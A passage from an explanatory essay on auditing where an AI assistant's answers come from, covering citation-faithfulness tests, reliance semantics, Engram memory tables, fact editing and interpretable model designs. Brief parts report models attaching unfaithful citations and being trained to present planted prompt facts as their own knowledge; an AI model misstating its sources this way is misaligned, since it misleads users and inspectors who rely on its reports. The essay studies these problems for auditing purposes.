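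For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, 9 to 15 percent of citations moved in this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent did on a fourth set based on other web pages. The control rate was zero, so the planted words caused almost all of these moves.

The control changed the result for passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. After planting, 79 to 90 percent of these passages were still cited somewhere in the answer, but without planting the figure was 100 percent, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen only cited passages. When they counted only citations for the planted claim, they found an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. The 55 percent from 2024 may be inflated for the same reason, depending on how strictly Wallat and colleagues matched citations to claims. The 57 percent doesn't have this problem, so its gap from the newer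 figures probably comes from the different models and ways of counting.

A citation that moves shows that the model attaches citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that Ledger's name came from memory, because the model could have taken the name from the article and then cited the wrong passage. A citation can also be unfaithful without moving, so an inspector who wants to know where Jane Doe's date came from should also change the date on the cited page.

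Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. On one set of questions, the agents' citations moved in 12.8 to 14.7 percent of cases, compared with 14.0 percent for the original model. The test would probably have detected a difference of about seven points but could have missed a smaller one. All the models received the same five passages, so the test didn't measure how the agents cite pages they find themselves.

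An assistant can also name its source in ordinary words. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that a model without special training nearly always names the prompt as the source when it follows a false fact placed there. But training can make a model present such a fact as its own knowledge. So if an assistant gives Jane Doe's birthday without naming a source, an inspector can't conclude that the date came from the weights, because it may be in a hidden prompt. Changing the date in that prompt and asking again would still show whether the answer depended on it.

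### When an assistant may rely on a record

Even if an answer depended on a record, the record may no longer justify it. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, give the example of Oma, who is renewing her passport with an AI agent's help. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The record of that check stays in the agent's context and is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one.

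Alglave and Cousot propose a formal semantics, a set of exact definitions, for when a system may rely on a message. It compares a claim with three bodies of knowledge: the accepted facts and rules of the domain, what the selected sources contain, and the messages in the current context. Each of these may support a claim, support its negation, support both or support neither. A claim is reliable if

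- the message actually asserts it;
- all three bodies of knowledge support it and none supports its negation;
- the source item supports this particular claim, and not merely a similar one.

Suppose the assistant's context contains the message "Jane Doe was born on 3 May 1980", but one retrieved article gives 3 May and another gives 5 March. The sources support both the claim and its negation, so the claim fails, even though the message is in the context and the assistant can quote an article for it.

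The last condition matters when a record leaves out detail. In the passport example, the app stores the same thumbnail for a clear scan of the old passport as for a blurred one. The thumbnail shows that Oma uploaded a scan, but not whether the passport number is legible. Similarly, a store that keeps only the year 1980 can't support either of Jane Doe's dates.

To justify an action, the system needs current evidence and the necessary permission as well as a reliable claim, and the application's policy must allow the action. With the original draft, Oma's agent meets all these conditions and may mark the application as ready. After the edit, the evidence about the form is out of date and Oma hasn't confirmed the new version, so the safeguard rejects the step and gives the reason. Likewise, an assistant that has checked a form with Jane Doe's old birthday would have to check it again after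 someone corrects the date.

The application has to supply the accepted knowledge, the meaning of each message and the rules about what supports what. Alglave and Cousot don't claim to construct or verify any of these. For Jane Doe, the accepted knowledge would have to include her true birthday, which may be the fact the inspector is missing. Their system can work with partial knowledge, but it then leaves some claims unsettled and gives no basis for acting on them.

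Their semantics also determines whether reliance is justified, which is different from whether it took place. In the passport example, a neural network given the same context can return either a correct message about the first draft or an unsupported one about the second. The safeguard accepts the correct message because the claim has support, whatever led the network to produce it. An assistant that recalled 5 March from its weights could therefore pass if the store happened to contain the same date. The system's required log would still help the inspector set up a rerun, because it records the context and sources of each step.

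### From one date to a whole answer

A biography or a completed form can depend on many facts. If an answer may depend on ten, the inspector can change each one separately in ten tests. Those tests miss pairs in which either fact alone is enough to support the answer, and ten facts form 45 pairs. Testing every combination of changed and unchanged facts takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests. At 50 runs per test, that is 51,200 answers.

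Auditors also have to determine whether each answer changed. A program can search for "17 November", but comparing whole biographies usually requires a model to act as judge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines how such judges fail when what they have learned conflicts with the reference answer they are supposed to use. A judge that has learned Jane Doe's real birthday might mark the test date as an error instead of recording that the answer followed the store.

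A correct final answer also doesn't show that the model used the facts it received. Feng and colleagues checked whether the written reasoning contained every fact needed for the answer. With the missing facts in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini answered 93.7 percent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, but only 70.8 percent of its replies were correct and included every necessary fact in the reasoning. Some models reached the right answer by luck, for example because an outdated president's spouse was born in the same place as the current president's spouse. A model may also use a fact without writing it down, so this check can't replace changing the fact and seeing whether the answer changes.

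Mistakes early in the reasoning often spread. Across the three kinds of problem, 8 to 15 percent of the required facts were the first omission in a chain, and another 8 to 32 percent were missing after such an omission. A change to Jane Doe's date could therefore alter many later statements, and the inspector would have to work out which of them depend on the date directly. Passing separate tests also doesn't guarantee success on a combination. In a toy world built by Quigley and Maynard, an agent interpreted each symbol accurately but failed on a combination of them that it hadn't met before.

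None of the five views passes the test for everything that an ordinary assistant writes. Changing a list made by questioning the model has no effect on the model's answers. Comparing an answer with its sources doesn't test whether the answer depended on them. An inspector who has the retrieved pages can test that by changing them and rerunning the assistant, but this only tests dependence on the supplied text, not on the weights.

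Methods that work inside the network can reach facts stored in the weights, but they give the inspector less control. Editing one date has side effects, which would accumulate if the inspector edited every fact behind a biography. Translations of activations can suggest where to intervene, but they are often wrong about details.

The external store comes closest to showing what an answer depended on. In a limited memory model, each lookup leaves a visible value that an inspector can change before the model continues. But the model's weights still determine what it looks up and what it writes without a lookup. Cyc can go further for conclusions its inference engine derives, because the recorded chain of steps is the computation itself. An inspector can remove a premise, run the engine again and see whether the conclusion still follows, perhaps through a different recorded chain. Once a language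 model adds its own statements to that conclusion, the chain no longer accounts for the whole answer.

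## What readable storage costs

An external store makes it easier to test what an answer depended on, but most assistants keep most of their facts in the weights. Distributed representations have advantages that a readable store lacks, and a developer who moves facts out of the weights may lose some of those advantages.

### The case for distributed representations

Storing facts in a model's parameters is supposed to save space. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled experiments that a language model can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The estimate holds even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits of memory. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters, such as Llama 2 7B, could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

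To see what this means for birthdays, suppose that they spread evenly over 100 years. Jane Doe's is then one of 36,525 dates, which takes

log₂ 36,525 ≈ 15.2 bits

to specify, or about 7.6 parameters. The model could hold about 920 million birthdays if it held nothing else. But 7.6 parameters at 8 bits each take up 61 bits of memory. A database could store the date in 16 bits and a number identifying one of 8 billion people in another 33, for a total of 49. Neither figure includes her name. So for facts that follow no pattern, the weights don't clearly save space. They save it where facts do follow a pattern, as with the plurals of English nouns, which a model can produce from a rule and a list of exceptions.

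Other estimates are of the same order. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and another that a model would need roughly a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata in 100 passes through the data. The limit seems to be real. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), a model given 10 percent more facts than its estimated capacity failed to memorise them all within 3,000 passes. The limit still matters for recent models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller of two models did much worse on knowledge tests, and attributes the gap to that model having fewer parameters.

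A stronger argument for distributed storage is that it lets a model generalise, for example by applying what it learned about chimpanzees to gorillas, whereas a lookup for a missing entry returns nothing. The same ability leads models to make up birthdays, but an assistant without it would be of little use for questions that nobody has answered before.

Weights can also represent conflicting evidence. Suppose that three articles in the training text give Jane Doe's birthday as 5 March and one gives 3 May. If p is the probability of 5 March and the rest goes to 3 May, training minimises

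−3 log p − log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.75. The model can keep both dates in proportion to the evidence, whereas a table with a single field for the date forces someone to choose. However, the probability doesn't show whether the three articles all copied the same press release. A store that kept both dates with their sources would take more space and tell an inspector more.

Finally, much knowledge doesn't fit into triples. Gao and colleagues distinguish facts from concepts, procedures, and knowledge about which strategies work and how reliable a piece of knowledge is. Text can express some of this, such as their example of a rule to check the order history before retrying an online purchase if the request times out after payment. But systems rarely record the conditions under which such a rule holds. Although Gao and colleagues want an explicit store at the centre of AI, they still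 consider implicit knowledge indispensable for perception, fluent writing and fast pattern recognition. A realistic proposal would therefore move particular facts such as birthdays into a store and leave the rest in the weights.

### A lookup table inside the network

Even that could weaken a model if it needs to memorise facts in order to learn to reason. The limited memory models showed no such loss, but they are very small. Better evidence comes from Engram, a design that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2026. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to avoid reconstructing fixed phrases and names through many layers of computation.

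Engram adds large tables of vectors to a few layers of a transformer. At each token, it works as follows:

1. Treat variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token.
2. Take the last two tokens and the last three. At the end of "When was Jane Doe", these are "Jane Doe" and "was Jane Doe".
3. Turn each sequence into row numbers with hash functions, which are fixed arithmetic rules. There are eight rules for each length, and each has its own table, so this gives 16 rows.
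4. Join the vectors in those rows into one vector e, and compute a key k = Ae and a value v = Be, where A and B are learned matrices.
5. Compare the key with the running vector x to decide how much of the value to add.

The last step uses a gate α, a number between 0 and 1. Leaving out some rescaling and a small smoothing step,

α = σ(x · k / √d), and x′ = x + αv,

where d is the length of the vectors and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the number in brackets is 2, the gate lets through 88 percent of the value, and if it is −2, only 12 percent. When a text is about a ship called *Jane Doe*, the gate can hold back what the table supplies about the person.

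Hashing keeps the tables small, but different phrases may share a row. Suppose "Jane" is token 12, "Doe" is token 35, and an 11-row table assigns each phrase a row by multiplying the first token number by 7, adding the second, and taking the remainder after division by 11. "Jane Doe" gives 119, which has a remainder of 9, so it goes in row 9. A phrase made of tokens 1 and 13 gives 20, so it also goes in row 9. A second table, which has 13 rows and multiplies by 3 instead of 7, puts the two phrases in rows 6 and 3. Phrases that share a row in one table usually have separate rows in the others.

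Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with ordinary mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for any one token. The other parameters are spare capacity that adds little computation. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and moved different shares of the spare parameters from the experts to Engram's tables. The loss, a measure of prediction error, followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest with about 20 to 25 percent of the spare parameters in the tables. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 without tables to 1.7109 near the best split.

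They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. The first two models listed here have 26.7 billion parameters each, and the third has 39.5 billion because its tables are larger. All three use the same amount of computation per token. The scores are percentages.

| Test | No tables | Tables with 5.7 billion parameters | Tables with 18.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
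| BBH, reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH, mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA, little-known subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.4 points on MMLU, but that gain was on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. Reasoning improved more than knowledge, with a gain of 5 points on BBH. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the tables freeing the early layers for other work. The vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without tables. So giving a network a separate memory doesn't have to weaken it, at least up to this size.

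### What the tables contain

Cheng and colleagues switched off the model's tables to find out what it used them for. The model kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests and 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The model had never trained without its tables, so part of the loss may come from the disruption itself.

The effect also appears in a downloadable model, which has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the tables to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*, the model's score on PopQA fell by 36.8 points from about 52. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

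The tables matter most for obscure subjects. In "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number, the model named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular. The model would probably depend heavily on the tables to recall a birthday as little known as Jane Doe's.

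But not every gain from such a memory comes from stored facts. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) built one without training a new table, by averaging the vectors a model already has for the last few tokens. Across six models, average scores on ten tests rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points, but scores on PopQA rose by at most 0.3. This method adds no facts, so some of Engram's gains in reasoning may also have little to do with knowledge.

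### Memory that has addresses but no readable entries

Researchers use the word "explicit" for two properties of a memory. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory as explicit if it is a separate component with its own way of finding entries. Engram meets this definition but not Gao and colleagues', which requires, as an audit does, entries that people can read.

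Suppose an inspector looks for Jane Doe's date in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model uses sequences of two, three and four tokens, with eight hash rules for each length, in two layers. The inspector can calculate exactly which 48 rows the model retrieves at "Doe". Each row contains 256 numbers, so the inspector gets 12,288 numbers, none of which is a date. Other token sequences also share these rows. The model distinguishes about 99,000 tokens, which could form 9.8 billion pairs, while each table has about 16 million rows. That is roughly 600 possible pairs per row, although most of them never occur in real text.

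An inspector also can't work back from the table to the people in it, because a row doesn't show which phrases retrieve it. "Jane A. Doe" retrieves mostly different rows from "Jane Doe", and "she" retrieves none of the rows that her name does.

A developer can nevertheless correct facts in such a table. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, did this in LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with tables of this kind. Their method first has the model reword a statement in several ways, because each wording retrieves different rows. It then works out a change δ that would make the model give the new answer, and divides it among the rows. For one number and two rows, it minimises

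(u₁ + u₂ − δ)² + λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂²,

where u₁ and u₂ are the changes to the rows and λ is larger for rows that many texts use. If δ is 1, λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 1, the rarely used row changes by 0.83 and the common one by only 0.08. This protects other texts that retrieve the common row.

After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the method succeeded on 99.5 percent of the edited statements and 97.0 percent of the rephrasings, and its score on neighbours fell only from 86.8 to 85.2 percent. Training only the rows that the original wording retrieved worked almost as well on the edited statements but succeeded on just 59.1 percent of the rephrasings. About 2 percent of the rephrasings retrieved none of the rows changed for their fact, and these made up half of the failures on rephrasings.

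Cai and colleagues also switched off the changes for one fact at a time. The model then tended to return to the old answer, but switching off the same number of unrelated changes made no difference. An inspector could use this test to show that an assistant's new date for Jane Doe depends on particular rows. Addresses therefore make it easier to correct facts and test which rows an answer depends on, but the inspector still can't list the facts in the table or find their sources.

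It may be possible to give the addresses some meaning. Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram v2*, tested a memory for models that process images as well as text. Its entries are still vectors, but its addresses come from the running vector, which the software converts into 128 codes with 16 possible values each. When one code had a particular value, the chance of a giraffe was 21.7 percent, compared with 2.4 percent otherwise expected. A simple program using all 128 codes together recovered 66 to 84 percent of the information about image content that it could get from the full vectors. Adding up the effects of individual codes recovered only 32 to 55 percent, so most of the meaning lies in combinations of codes.

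### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train the network so that people can understand its parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by setting most weights to zero after every training step, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections to follow.

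The researchers trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest part of each network, called a circuit, that could do a simple task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. For example, one model closed strings with the right kind of quotation mark using a circuit of nine connections, in which two units detected the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end. Another circuit estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the text, which suggested that long lists would cause errors, and tests confirmed this.

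*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable function, far more than in ordinary models. But these results are mainly about simple patterns in text and code, and don't show that anyone could read a fact such as a birthday from the weights.

Sparsity seriously reduces a model's capability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but the OpenAI team couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and called sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports this limit and a much higher training cost. If the estimate of 2 bits per parameter also applied to sparse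 models, one with 50 million nonzero weights could store 100 million bits, 1/140 of what a 7-billion-parameter model can hold.

Training a model on named concepts costs much less. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters. They compiled more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to label text with them. Just before the output, the model splits its vector so that the score of each possible word is an exact sum:

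score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

If the three parts of the score for "May" were 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5, an inspector could tell that named concepts supplied half of it. People can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output, and the system can retrieve similar passages from the training data.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without this structure, across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. The structure made the models slightly worse, by an amount that didn't grow with scale, and the named concepts accounted for more of the predictions as scale increased. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap reflects both the structure and the smaller amount of training, so the paired models are better evidence of the structure's effect.

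A concept is much broader than a fact, though, and 33,000 concepts can't include one for each person's birthday. A concept such as "dates of birth" would probably raise the scores of all twelve months. The preference for May over March would then have to come from a combination of concepts or from the parts without names.

### The remaining costs

An inspector can look up Jane Doe's date directly only in a store with readable entries. Such a store has four main drawbacks, and cheaper AI annotation reduces some of them more than others.

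**Annotation.** Writing the entries was once the largest expense, and Cyc took 2,000 person-years. Models can now do most of the writing. Steerling's annotator labelled over a trillion tokens, and *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* describes knowledge graphs with 5.9 billion links, which language models built from more than 50 million documents. GPTKB 2.0 produced about 5,500 triples per dollar. Checking is still expensive, because at one minute per triple, people would need 640,000 hours, or about 320 working years, to check all 38.4 million. Another model could check them for much less money, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

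**Upkeep.** Volunteers have to keep correcting Wikidata as the world changes. AI should reduce this work too, since methods such as ERASE can do part of it, although they can miss entries that need revision. Gao and colleagues see processing stored knowledge, rather than discovering or using it, as the main bottleneck for explicit knowledge. Facts in a model's weights also go out of date, so developers who avoid a readable store still have to keep facts current.

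**Delay and memory.** Engram's row numbers depend only on the text so far, so the software can fetch the rows while the first layers are still running. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters, kept in the computer's main memory, to two models, the models produced at most 2.8 percent fewer tokens per second. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 7 to 8 percent in simulations of the same kind of lookup in other models, or 7 to 9 percent when several servers shared one memory.

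Lookup in a readable store can't start as early if the model first has to write a query, and retrieved text adds further delay by lengthening the prompt. AI annotation doesn't shorten either delay. Memory is less of an obstacle. The tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take up 203 gigabytes, and DeepSeek (2026) still lowered its prices when it released the model, though other design changes also reduced its costs. At 100 bytes per entry, Feldman and colleagues' database of 2.2 billion entries would take up a similar amount, 220 gigabytes, plus space for the vectors used to search it.

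Better annotation can reduce wrong lookups by giving each relation a single name and each person an identifier. But cheap annotation also leads to larger stores, with more entries that resemble the right one. Suppose an unrelated entry has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the similarity threshold for a given query. A store of 54.6 million triples would then produce 0.05 false matches per query on average, and a store of 2.2 billion would produce 2.2. A false match does harm if it ranks above the right entry or if the right entry is missing. Identifiers would keep the assistant from using Joan's birthday in place of Jane's, but it would still have to work out which Jane Doe the user means.
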